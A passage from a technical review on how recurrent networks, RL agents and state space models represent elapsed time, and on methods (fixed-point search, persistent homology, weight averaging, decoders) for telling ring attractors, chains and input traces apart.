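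Reinforcement learning also adds a timing target that isn't in the task description. These agents learn to estimate the value of their situation, which is the expected reward discounted for the wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that is $k$ steps away is worth $0.99^k$. Over a 40-step delay this value climbs from 0.67 to 1, so the network has to track time even if its choice never depends on it.

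To test this explanation, the experimenters built agents with separate recurrent networks for value and for choosing actions. Many failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network had time cells and ramping cells, which carried almost no information about the stimulus. The action network oscillated, had almost no ramping cells and distinguished left from right. This supports the idea that value learning produces ramps and single-peaked time cells, although the evidence comes only from the agents that learned.

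Setting units to zero throughout a trial impaired performance equally whether they were time cells, ramping cells or chosen at random. In another experiment, the researchers hid units' activity from the downstream layers but left the recurrent dynamics intact. Performance then fell only when far more units were hidden. The units therefore contribute mainly by sustaining one another's activity. Removing units left performance largely intact on the task that required no memory.

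When the agent could move around a small arena during the delay, some units again had reliable time courses. But shuffling time no longer significantly reduced the information they carried, whereas shuffling location did. A unit that seems to encode the tenth second may instead encode where the agent usually is by then, so the behavioural clock can produce apparent time cells even in a recurrent agent.

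### How a rotating state gives a unit its moment

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, argue that time cells can come from the mathematics of a linear memory. In their model each state unit is a complex number, equivalent to a pair of real ones, and evolves independently of the others. Without input, such a pair $(u, v)$ follows

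$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -a & -\omega \\ \omega & -a \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues are $-a \pm i\omega$, so the state rotates at rate $\omega$ and decays at rate $a$. If it starts at an angle $\varphi$ behind the positive $u$ axis, then

$$u(t) = A e^{-at}\cos(\omega t - \varphi), \qquad t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\varphi - \arctan(a/\omega)}{\omega} .$$

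Suppose the state makes half a turn in a 30-step delay and decays by about 1% per step. A unit with a starting angle of 90 degrees peaks at step 14, and one with a starting angle of 180 degrees peaks at step 29. At 0 degrees, activity is highest at the start and then falls. Units with different angles or rotation rates peak at different times, so a population of them forms a sequence when sorted by peak time. The same rotation produces the ramping cells, because half a cosine wave has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, above the threshold of 0.9 that Lu and colleagues used to identify a ramp.

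Without rotation, each unit's activity would only decay from its starting value, because these units don't drive one another as the units of a synfire chain do.

A rotating state produces a time cell with a broad peak. In the example, the unit that peaks mid-delay stays above half its maximum for about 20 of the 30 steps. Rotating faster narrows the peak but repeats it. A unit above half its maximum for only 3 steps at a time would complete a turn every 9 steps and peak three or four times during the delay. A single state unit can't produce a peak that is both narrow and unique, but a readout can by adding many rotations together.

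A unit's peak may not occur at a fixed time after the delay begins. A steady stimulus of length $L$ keeps pushing the state while it rotates. If there is little decay, the state starts the delay $\omega L/2$ further around its rotation, so a stimulus that lasts 20 steps longer makes the unit peak 10 steps earlier. This shift is useful for remembering how long the stimulus lasted, but averaging over trials with stimuli of different lengths would hide it.

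### Learned, or there from the start?

Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their model to pick the longest of three stimuli separated by 30-step delays. It reached 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for an LSTM with the same number of units and the same amount of compute. Using much the same criteria as the 2023 study, they classified 21% of the model's state units as time cells and 62% as ramping cells.

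The team set the starting eigenvalues with HiPPO, a method that chooses them so that the state stores a compressed history of its input. To test how much this choice mattered, they tried other starting values and counted how many steps of a 30-step delay had at least one unit whose activity peaked then.

| Starting eigenvalues | Steps with a peak, before training | After training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
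| HiPPO | 13.7 | 13.5 | 88.1% |
| A simple ladder, $-\tfrac12 + i\pi n$ | 14.6 | 16.4 | 85.8% |
| HiPPO's range, evenly spaced | 21.0 | 8.5 | 65.6% |
| Real numbers only | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.8% |
| Random complex numbers | 2.1 | 2.6 | 86.9% |

The sequence was present before training and hardly changed during it, so the model didn't learn it. It depends on the starting eigenvalues, whose rotation and decay rates have to suit the delay. Random complex eigenvalues gave almost no sequence, even though the recurrence was still linear. If decay were much faster than rotation, activity would die away before reaching a later peak. On the simple ladder, the slowest rotating unit still has 37% of its amplitude after a full turn. "Naturally" in the title therefore means "with well-chosen starting values". Starting weights also largely determined whether Keller and colleagues' networks carried waves.

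The last two rows also show that the task doesn't require a sequence. Having one did help when the experimenters trained only the readout and froze everything else at its starting values. The HiPPO model then reached 50% accuracy, while the random model stayed at 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM did much better on its own task, perhaps because the image network in front of it could still learn.

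When Lu and colleagues lengthened the delay from 30 to 100 steps without retraining, the peaks covered the longer interval. They describe the sequence as stretched, but they re-sorted the units first and found that individual units did not keep their relative positions. In a linear model with the same starting state and no input, the first 30 steps must be identical however long the delay lasts, so this can't be temporal scaling. Accuracy fell, and retraining the readout restored part of it when the model was initialized with HiPPO but not with random values.

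Linear oscillations also need fine-tuning, since they last only if their eigenvalues have a magnitude of exactly 1. At 0.99, an oscillation shrinks to 13% in 200 steps. In *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) found that purely linear networks could partly solve a task that required copying a list after 200 steps. Making a single unit nonlinear often gave perfect recall. Without input, one such network settled into a 100-step cycle, so one nonlinear unit can be enough to stabilize an oscillation.

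### Larger recurrent models

Few studies have looked for time cells in large recurrent models. The agents and state space models above have between 8 and 256 recurrent units, and research on larger systems has mostly focused on other questions. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) examined a 512-unit agent that foraged in a large simulated landscape. They tested whether the agent's state encoded its past and future positions, but not whether it encoded elapsed time.

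The closest study of a recurrent language model is *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026), which analysed versions of Mamba, a state space model, with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each word, every layer computes a step size that determines how much old memory it discards. In the best layer, these step sizes explained 22% of the variance in how long people spent reading each word. However, a step size measures how strongly a word updates the memory, not how much time has passed.

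Mamba's state also lacks the rotation that makes Lu and colleagues' units most active at particular moments. Each step multiplies Mamba's memory entries by a real number between 0 and 1, so without new input they can only fade. A readout could still produce a delayed peak by subtracting one fading entry from another. If the two start equal and decay at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per word, their difference is greatest after about seven words. Time cells in Mamba would therefore be more likely to appear in a layer's output than in its memory entries.

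Diffusion language models write by gradually filling in masked text. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that a small trained network can use the internal activity for a single token to estimate how far this process has advanced. But these models are not recurrent networks in the sense used here. The text passed from one step to the next contains fewer and fewer masks, so the timing information may come from the model's input, as it came from gaze position in the feedforward agent.

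## Recovering a ring or a chain from weights and activity

Researchers have tested whether a trained network contains a ring or a chain by sorting its activity, searching for its fixed points and averaging its weights. These methods establish different things, and several can give a positive result for a network that has neither structure.

### Sorting noise produces a diagonal

To show a neural sequence, experimenters usually plot each unit's activity as a row, with time running from left to right, and order the rows by when each unit peaks. This ordering produces a bright diagonal for a sequence, but it also produces one for noise.

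Sorting units by when their activity peaks can make random variation look like a sequence. For example, 200 units might have activity unrelated to the time in the trial, with each unit's trial-averaged firing rate varying randomly across 50 time bins around a mean of 10 spikes per second, with a standard deviation of 2. About four units peak in each bin, and sorting them with the earliest peaks at the top and the latest at the bottom produces a diagonal. The highest of 50 values from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so rates along the diagonal average 14.5 spikes per second, against 9.9 elsewhere. Smoothing over neighbouring bins makes the result look even more like a real sequence, because it turns isolated peaks into humps.

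To avoid a spurious sequence, one can set the order with half the trials and plot the other half. In the example, the rates along the diagonal then average 10, give or take 0.2, and the sequence disappears, whereas a real sequence would remain. Zhang and Zador (2023) plotted neurons' activity on odd trials in the order of their peaks on even trials. *Two-photon calcium imaging of the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus* describes a more thorough version that splits the trials randomly 1,000 times and correlates the neurons' peak times in the two halves. The correlation is 1 if each neuron peaks at the same time on every trial, and would be 0, give or take 0.07, for the 200 random units.

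An order found under one condition can also be tested on another. Akhlaghpour, Wiskerke and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, recorded 105 neurons in nine rats that had to remember a lever's position for 1, 5 or 10 seconds. They sorted the neurons by their peaks in the 10-second trials and found the same order in the shorter ones. When they shifted each neuron's spikes randomly in time and sorted again, the new order no longer appeared in the shorter trials. The sequence remained when they used only periods in which the rat was waiting at the same spot, so the animal's position did not explain it.

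Trained networks need this second kind of control more than animals do. A network without noise does the same thing on every identical trial, so even one with random weights passes the split-half test perfectly. The firing order should come from trials with one delay, starting state or sample of noise, and the plot from trials with another, with the untrained network as a comparison. Passing this test shows that the firing order is reproducible, but does not identify the mechanism that produces it.

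### Searching for fixed points

Many studies of trained RNNs look for fixed points with a method that Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced. Write the network's equation as $dx/dt = F(x)$ and define

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2 ,$$

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary trials and save several hundred of the states that it passes through.
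2. Choose an input to hold constant, such as zero for a memory delay.
3. Starting from each saved state, let an optimiser change the state (the weights stay as they are) to lower $q$, until $q$ stops falling or drops below a chosen tolerance.
4. Merge the results that lie in the same place.
5. Calculate the Jacobian matrix $M$ at each remaining point, and use its eigenvalues to tell stable points from saddles. Eigenvalues near zero mark directions in which the state hardly moves.

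Running the network would find only the stable fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels, which gives eight memories. From 600 saved states, the search found 26 fixed points: eight stable ones for the memories, 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with four unstable directions. Pulses of intermediate size carried the state close to a saddle before it settled, so the saddles help switch the network from one memory to another.

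The search doesn't guarantee that every fixed point has been found, but in networks of threshold-linear units an exact search is sometimes practical. Once we specify which units are active, the network is linear, and solving one set of equations gives a candidate fixed point. The candidate is genuine if it makes those same units active. A network of 128 units has $2^{128}$ on-off patterns, too many to try. But if the weight matrix has rank 2, all the fixed points lie in a plane, which the 128 thresholds divide into at most 8,257 regions, each with one on-off pattern. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) presents a search of this kind that finds every fixed point. In one such network, an approximate method missed some of the 17 fixed points.

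Eigenvalues near zero are hard to interpret because the theorem that justifies linearising at a fixed point requires every eigenvalue to have a nonzero real part. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that this limitation has caused few problems in practice. It matters for rings, though, because every point on a continuous attractor violates the condition.

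The search itself can produce a zero eigenvalue. The gradient of $q$ is $M^{\mathsf T}F$. If the optimiser converges to a point where $F$ is not zero, this gradient is still zero, so $M$ has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In the slow-point model of Kurtkaya and colleagues, $dx/dt = x^2 + r$ with positive $r$, the search stops at the ghost, $x = 0$. The eigenvalue there, $2x$, is zero, although the network stores nothing at that point.

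### How slow points come to look like a continuum

Sussillo and Barak also trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to store two numbers. The states with $q$ below $10^{-4}$ formed a two-dimensional sheet, and each had two eigenvalues close to zero. Only two states were true fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. The network's state drifted visibly along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds.

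Whether such a sheet or ring appears unbroken depends on the tolerance. Suppose a ring has a radius of 1 and the stored angle follows $d\theta/dt = -0.01\sin 4\theta$, with time measured in time constants. The ring then has four stable fixed points and four saddles.

| Tolerance on $q$ | Share of the ring accepted | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 100% | An unbroken circle |
| $10^{-6}$ | 9% | Eight short arcs |
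| $10^{-8}$ | 0.9% | Eight dots |

With a time constant of 100 ms, the angle drifts at up to 5.7 degrees per second, and almost every stored angle ends up near one of the four stable angles within ten seconds. At the loosest tolerance, this ring would still look like a continuum. If the optimiser stops as soon as $q$ is low enough, the points it returns also stay close to the saved states, which already cover the ring.

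There is no standard tolerance. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) accepts any speed below 0.01, equivalent to a $q$ of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) requires $q$ below $10^{-10}$, but defines $q$ slightly differently. Reporting the drift in degrees per second is more informative, and Ságodi and colleagues use this drift to measure distance from a true attractor.

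Network size also matters. When irregularities in the weights are independent, their effects on a bump's position partly cancel, and the drift typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$. A network of 4,000 units then drifts about six times more slowly than an equally irregular network of 100, so it looks more like a continuum over the same trial. But $q$ sums the squared speeds of all the units. For the same drift in degrees per second, $q$ is 40 times larger in the bigger network, so the two networks need different tolerances for $q$.

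### Looking for a loop in the activity

The fixed point search requires the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. Persistent homology uses only recorded states and tests whether they form a loop. A helix seen from one end can look like a circle in a plot of the first two principal components, but persistent homology distinguishes the two if the analysis keeps enough dimensions.

One way to find a loop in a set of states is to connect every two states closer than some distance $d$, fill in every triangle whose three sides are connected, and then increase $d$. For 60 states spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring states connect into a loop when $d$ passes 0.10. At 1.73, triangles that span the centre fill the hole and the loop disappears. By contrast, a loop that noise produces by chance usually fills in soon after it appears. The same calculation can count separate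 pieces and enclosed cavities. A ring has one piece and one loop, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) has one piece, two loops and one cavity.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to their path-integrating networks. They reduced the activity to seven principal components and measured the distance between activity patterns as an angle, which ignores differences in overall firing.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports that the recorded activity of mouse head direction neurons forms one connected piece with one hole, both while the animals were awake and during REM sleep. Grid cell activity should form a torus, and *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* found a torus in five of six rat grid modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module where no torus was found in either state had only 72 recorded cells,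 which may have been too few. Failing to find a loop is therefore weak evidence against a ring unless the same analysis can find a known ring in a sample of the same size.

A loop in the activity is weak evidence about how the network is wired. In simulated grid cells, *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* obtained the same torus with one-dimensional and two-dimensional arrangements of connections. The calculation also discards the order in which the states occurred, so it can't distinguish activity that stays in place on the loop from activity that moves around it.

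### Three tests for a loop

A loop of states may be a ring attractor, a limit cycle or a trace of the input. A feedforward layer of units that respond to the current heading would produce the same loop as a ring attractor, without any recurrent connections. Khona and Fiete point out that activity in such a layer also recovers quickly from disturbances, so a return to the loop doesn't prove that the network generates it.

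An experimenter with access to the network can freeze the input at its present value, push the state along the loop, and push it off the loop. The outcomes should be:

| Test | Ring attractor | Limit cycle | Trace of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the input | Stays where it is | Keeps going round | Stays where it is |
| Push along the loop | Stays at the new place | Keeps going, ahead or behind | Returns to the old place |
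| Push off the loop | Returns to the loop near the same angle | Returns to the loop, perhaps ahead or behind | Returns to the old place |

Holding the input constant identifies a limit cycle, and pushing the state along the loop then distinguishes a ring attractor from a trace. Pushing the state off the loop tests whether the loop attracts nearby states. A linear oscillation that neither grows nor decays also follows a closed path, but after a push off that path it continues on a larger or smaller one.

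The input must be constant during these tests. To test for a trace, one can instead replace the input with one that contains no angle. The activity of a trace should then lose the angle entirely, while a ring attractor keeps it. Sleep is a rough equivalent of this test for head direction cells, whose loop persists without visual cues or movement.

Because the loop is curved, a large straight push along it moves the state partly off the loop, so it is better to replace the state with one recorded at another angle. A random push points almost entirely off the loop. With $N$ units, only about $1/\sqrt N$ of its length points along the loop, or a tenth with 100 units.

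How long to watch the network's activity depends on the task. A limit cycle that takes an hour moves only 1 degree in ten seconds, so for a ten-second memory it works as well as a ring attractor. The lesions of compass and shifter units went further than these three tests by identifying which connections held the heading network's bump in place and which moved it.

### Finding the pattern in the weights

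Researchers can average the weights by separation, as Rajan and colleagues did, after sorting the units by preferred angle for a suspected ring or by peak time for a suspected chain. The share of the variance in the weights that the average profile, $m$, explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\left[m(\theta_i - \theta_j) - \bar W\right]^2}{\sum_{i,j}\left[W_{ij} - \bar W\right]^2} ,$$

where $\bar W$ is the mean weight. With $N$ evenly spaced units there are $N$ averages for $N^2$ weights, so a random matrix gives about $1/N$ by chance. Sorting by preferences that depend on the weights raises this level, as it does with peak times, so an untrained network is again the proper baseline.

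A small $R^2$ does not rule out a ring. Suppose the weights are a ring's cosine plus independent noise:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\left[J_0 + J_1\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)\right] + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,z_{ij}, \qquad R^2 \approx \frac{J_1^2/2}{J_1^2/2 + N\sigma^2} ,$$

where each $z_{ij}$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With $J_1 = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the profile explains 24% of the variance in a network of 100 units, 3% with 1,000 units and 0.8% with 4,000. Anyone looking at the largest of these matrices would see only noise. But the cosine part has an eigenvalue of $J_1/2 = 2$ at every size, large enough to sustain a bump, and the eigenvalues of the random part stay within about 0.5. Its contributions to a unit's input mostly cancel, while those of the cosine add up.

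*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) builds a ring attractor by adding a rank-two part to random weights. The theory predicts a continuous ring, and a simulation with 4,000 units illustrates it. In a finite network, the random part should still cause some drift along the ring. With other settings, the activity can fluctuate chaotically while it moves slowly along the ring.

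Duplicate units can hide a ring more thoroughly. If each unit is replaced by two copies with identical inputs, the copies also have identical activity. Where the original unit had an outgoing weight of 1, one copy can have a weight of 5 and the other a weight of −4. The target receives the same total input, so the network behaves identically. Choosing a different such pair for every connection can make the weight matrix look arbitrarily disordered. Averaging the weights by preferred angle still recovers the ring, because the two copies prefer the same angle and their weights are averaged together.

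Sorting fails if single units have no clear preference. *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits* (Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2025) addresses this problem for real neurons. Recordings from mammals appear to lack the symmetry that classical ring models require, and the paper examines how neurons with disordered individual properties can still produce orderly collective dynamics. The hidden waves that Karuvally and colleagues found are a related case, since no ordering of the units reveals them.

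A weight profile is stronger evidence if it can produce the activity by itself. Rajan and colleagues ran networks rebuilt from averaged weights alone, and the same test applies to any ring or chain. If the network still holds or moves the bump without the residual weights, the profile is a sufficient mechanism, even if it explains little of the variance in the weights.

### Reducing a network to its slow movements

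Two methods from October 2025 aim to replace clouds of slow points with the curves and surfaces that organise the activity.

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose the tolerance for slow points subjectively and that a linear approximation can't describe a region with several fixed points or a limit cycle. Their method starts at one known fixed point, where the eigenvectors with the slowest or unstable eigenvalues span a line or a plane. Further away, the line or plane continues as a curved surface that nearby states quickly approach. Using simulated runs of the network, they fit one polynomial to the shape of this surface and another to the movement along it. Two equations can then replace hundreds, and solving them reveals the fixed points and cycles.

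They tried this on a 256-unit network, taken from earlier work, that remembered an angle during a delay. Researchers had described its circle of slow points as a ring attractor. The reduced model contained a closed loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and slow paths from the unstable point to the stable one on both sides. By the rule for rippled rings, one stable point means an average long-run error of 90 degrees, the same as guessing, so the network could do its task only because the drift was slow.

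The loop agrees with what Ságodi and colleagues had found, but the number of fixed points is less certain. The polynomials were of third order, and two cubic equations in two unknowns have at most nine isolated solutions, so the fit couldn't have shown a ring with 24 stable angles. The typical error in the predicted paths was also around 10%, and on a nearly flat ring a small error can add or remove fixed points. Checking each predicted point in the full network would settle the number.

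Limit cycles suit the method better. For a 100-unit network that produced a sine wave at 1.91 Hz, the reduced model had a cycle at 1.92 Hz. Sussillo and Barak had analysed a similar network through the fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, where the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the oscillation's frequency. The reduced model also contains the cycle to which the activity converges.

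In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) trace the stable and unstable manifolds of each saddle in a threshold-linear network. The stable manifold contains the states that end up at the saddle, and the unstable manifold contains those that flow out from it. On a ring with isolated resting angles, the saddles' unstable manifolds would form the ring, and their stable manifolds would separate the angles that drift to one resting point from those that drift to the next.

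Such a network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so near a saddle its stable and unstable manifolds are flat and the eigenvectors give their directions. The algorithm samples points on a flat piece, runs them forwards or backwards in time until they enter a region with different active units, fits a new piece there, and repeats. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the boundary between the choices was about equally far from the two stable points (0.34 and 0.32), so a disturbance of a given size should be about equally likely to overturn either choice.

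Running time backwards requires each state to have only one predecessor, so Eisenmann and colleagues add a term to the training error to encourage this. A network trained by someone else may not meet the condition. The method also depends on another search to find the saddles, and it breaks down where chaos folds the manifolds endlessly. The trained networks that Eisenmann and colleagues describe in most detail have 2 to 25 units, far fewer than most networks that have learned rings.

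### When noise drives the loop

Both methods, like the fixed point search, analyse a network under constant input. A third study from October 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, shows how that can miss the mechanism. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different outputs. The RNNs received only fresh random noise as input at every step. Training compared whole sets of output sequences, so the networks had to match the statistics of the jumps but not their timing on any particular run.

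Without input, all activity in the trained networks that were analysed fell to a single fixed point, although one might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state. With noise, the activity of a network that imitated a two-state model went round a closed orbit in one direction. It lingered in two slow regions, one for each typical output, and crossed quickly between them. The orbit widened in proportion to the variance of the noise. Linearising at the fixed point revealed little about this orbit, because the activity stays near that point only when there is no noise.

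Torre and colleagues restarted the network many times from each place along the orbit and counted the steps until its most likely output changed. Where this took more than eight steps, the activity followed different paths depending on the noise. Where it took fewer than two, the paths were nearly the same regardless of the noise. The regions in between were "kick zones", from which the activity could either fall back or cross over.

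The kicks can be explained from the weights. In the two-state network, which had 150 units, two groups totalling about 70 units accumulated the noise. Each group excited itself, inhibited the other and drove its own set of three "kick neurons". Once the accumulated noise pushed these neurons above their threshold, they moved the network's activity to the other slow region. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise from the group that drove them, kept the activity where it was. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot.

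The recurrent weights of this network determine the orbit's direction and slow regions, and the noise has no loop in it. The three tests for a loop would still make the orbit look like a trace of the input, because it disappears when the noise is frozen at zero. Replacing the input with a new random sample of the same variance would distinguish the two cases. A trace would follow the new sample, whereas this network would go round the same orbit and cross between its slow regions at different times.

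## When elapsed time can be read from the network

A network's mechanism also limits what we can learn about elapsed time from its activity. Experimenters read this time with a decoder, which uses a single snapshot of activity to estimate how long ago an event happened. They fit the decoder to trials in which they know the true time.

### What a decoder needs

Activity has to start from nearly the same state each time the event occurs. If a bump moves at 1 radian per second but its starting angle varies by 0.3 radians between trials, the estimates will be off by about 0.3 seconds however good the decoder is. The activity also must not stop changing or return to an earlier state, because the decoder gives the same estimate for any two moments with the same state.

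Activity must also move fast enough to stand out from the noise. If noise scatters the state along its path by $\sigma$ and the state moves at speed $v$, the timing error is roughly $\sigma/v$. A remembered angle that drifts by 0.1 degrees per second, with a scatter of 1 degree, gives a timing error of 10 seconds. This drift is too slow to be a useful clock, though it hardly harms the memory.

Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020), in *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, applied these ideas to recordings from monkeys in four experiments. They trained a classifier to distinguish two moments of a delay and tested it on trials it had not seen. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier cannot tell the two moments apart. They did not rely on speed alone because recorded activity jitters even at a fixed point, which would have made speed misleading.

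They also measured how far a decoder's estimates typically fell from the true time. Always guessing the middle of a three-second delay gives a typical error of only 0.87 seconds, so the decoder's error should be compared with that baseline. Time was easier to decode in tasks that required the monkeys to track it, even though one of those datasets had only 48 neurons. In a task that didn't require timing, with 139 to 160 neurons, the classifier could separate two moments only if they were far enough apart.

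A decoder that is supposed to read time in general also has to be tested on trials of a different kind from those used to fit it. If an experimenter fits a decoder to a 3-second interval and tests it on a 6-second one, a scaled code will give estimates that are half the true time. An absolute code will give correct estimates for the first 3 seconds, and a stimulus-specific code will give meaningless ones.

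### What each mechanism can tell

| Mechanism | What one snapshot gives | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resting ring | The stored angle, but no time | Once the bump has settled |
| Moving bump or limit cycle | Time since the start | After one full turn |
| Chain | Time since the trigger | After the last group fires |
| Scaled sequence | Fraction of the interval elapsed | If the speed is unknown |

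A resting ring's activity changes briefly while its bump forms. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (2023) notes that ring models and other attractor models then let the same decoder read the memory throughout the delay. This stability is useful for memory, but stable activity doesn't indicate how much time has passed. Noise makes the bump move randomly, so a decoder that knew the starting angle could estimate the elapsed time from how far the bump had moved. But the squared distance varies so much that the typical error would be about 140% of the elapsed time.

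If a moving bump takes 6.3 seconds per turn, its position can be used to read elapsed time for up to 6.3 seconds. The frame-marking agent of Pednekar and colleagues stayed within the limit of one turn, because its oscillation had the same period as the interval it timed. When a cue marked the start of timing, the large oscillations appeared mainly after the cue.

Two cycles with different periods can together time a longer interval than either can alone. If one takes 3 seconds and the other 4, the pair returns to its starting state only after 12 seconds. An external rhythm can keep timing errors from building up. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes a 2024 study by Pals and colleagues in which the internal oscillation of a trained RNN locked to an external one. The phase of a locked oscillation still repeats every cycle.

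In a chain, the decoder only has to identify which group of neurons is active, as the readout neurons in Maes and colleagues' model learned to do. The chain's length limits the interval it can cover, and the decoder cannot distinguish one second of silence from ten after activity reaches the end.

The halfway point of a scaled sequence could mean that 300 ms of a 600 ms interval have passed, or 600 ms of a 1,200 ms interval. To convert the fraction to seconds, a decoder also needs the speed of the sequence. In Bi and Zhou's networks, it can get the speed from the non-scaling activity, whose average level changes with the interval.

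### How timing errors grow

Timing noise accumulates as a bump moves. If the bump moves at speed $\omega$ and noise spreads it with diffusion constant $D$, the variance of its angle after a time $t$ is $2Dt$. The typical timing error is therefore

$$\Delta t = \frac{\sqrt{2Dt}}{\omega} .$$

With $\omega = 1$ radian per second and $D = 0.005$ rad² per second, the error is 0.1 seconds after 1 second and 0.2 seconds after 4 seconds. The relative error falls from 10% to 5%.

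Near the end of the turn, after 6.1 seconds, the error has grown to 0.25 seconds. On about 23% of trials the bump has already passed its starting point by then, so a decoder would output an elapsed time near zero.

In animals, by contrast, the relative error stays roughly constant over a wide range of intervals, as Weber's law describes. Variation in the bump's speed can produce this pattern, although independent nudges to the bump cannot. If the speed also differs by 10% from trial to trial, this adds an error of 0.1 seconds after 1 second and 0.4 seconds after 4 seconds. The total relative error is then 14% after 1 second and 11% after 4 seconds, and would level off at 10% if the clock could run longer. A decoder whose estimate of a scaled sequence's speed is off by a fixed percentage makes the same kind of error.

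A population of time cells could also produce Weber's law if cells that peak later have broader peaks, spaced further apart. The population would then distinguish 4 seconds from 4.4 as well as it distinguishes 1 second from 1.1. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) built a memory of this kind into agents, and its units resembled the time cells of mammals. In 2023, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained agents that had no such memory built in. Many units peaked early in the delay, and later peaks were broader.

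This resemblance does not guarantee human-like timing. In the 2026 Chronocooked benchmark, Pednekar and colleagues had recurrent agents judge whether durations were short or long. The agents' choices followed curves shaped roughly like those of humans, but the researchers found no quantitative evidence that the agents timed as humans do.

### Why sequences may suit other brain areas

A computer can fit almost any decoder, but a brain area that receives the activity can use fewer kinds. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2020), in *Neural Sequences as an Optimal Dynamical Regime for the Readout of Time*, asked whether some patterns of activity are easier for such an area to read. They trained eight mice with two odours, one followed by a reward after 3 seconds and the other after 6. A mouse that licked before half the interval had passed received no reward.

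They recorded 81 to 263 neurons per mouse in the secondary motor cortex and, at the same time, 157 to 288 in the dorsolateral striatum. Given equal numbers of neurons, a standard decoder read elapsed time about equally well from the two areas. A decoder fitted to short trials did worse on long ones. It predicted the fraction elapsed better than the number of seconds, but both areas contained a mixture of scaled and unscaled responses.

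The areas differed in how sequential their activity was. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues modified Orhan and Ma's index so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SqI} = \frac{-\sum_b p_b \ln p_b}{\ln M} \times \left[1 - \left\langle \frac{-\sum_i a_i(t) \ln a_i(t)}{\ln N} \right\rangle_t\right] .$$

The first factor is the entropy of the peak times from the original index, divided by its greatest possible value for $M$ time bins. In the second factor, $N$ is the number of units and $a_i(t)$ is unit $i$'s share of all activity at time $t$. This factor is 1 if a single unit is active at each moment and 0 if all are equally active. Steady firing with randomly scattered peaks now scores close to 0, whereas a sequence in which 5 of 100 units are equally active at each moment scores 0.65. The paper acknowledges that shuffling the time bins of a sequence would still leave its score high.

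The striatum scored higher than the cortex for both intervals, mainly because fewer of its neurons were active at once. To see whether this mattered, the team simulated five output units, each having to respond at a different time. They allowed only non-negative weights, because the neurons projecting from one area to another are usually all excitatory or all inhibitory. The outputs matched their targets better when they received striatal activity than when they received cortical activity.

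The team then repeated the test with 15 artificial patterns of 100 units, including ramps, decaying activity, waves of different frequencies and sequences of different widths. The outputs performed better when the pattern was more sequential, with a correlation of 0.89.

Non-negative weights favour sequences for a simple reason. Patterns are easiest to combine flexibly when they are orthogonal, which for two units means

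$$\sum_t r_i(t)\, r_j(t) = 0 .$$

Firing rates are never negative, so this sum can be zero only if the two units are never active together. Therefore, only non-overlapping responses can be orthogonal. A downstream neuron can build any time course from a sequence by strengthening the synapses from units that fire at the right moments, but from rising ramps with non-negative weights it can only produce another rising ramp.

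Both areas carried the same information about time, so these results support a claim only about how easily time can be read out when the signs of the inputs are constrained. Local inhibitory neurons could reverse the sign of some inputs, which would relax this constraint. The targets also favored sequences, because each target was itself a brief response at one moment.

### What ramps can do

If the network only has to respond at the end of an interval, a ramp is enough, because a downstream neuron can fire when the ramp crosses a threshold. To respond only in the middle, the circuit needs an additional layer of neurons with thresholds, because any weighted sum of straight ramps is another straight line, even with negative weights. For example, one neuron could switch on at 2 seconds and excite the output, and another could switch on at 3 seconds and inhibit it. The output would then respond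 only between 2 and 3 seconds.

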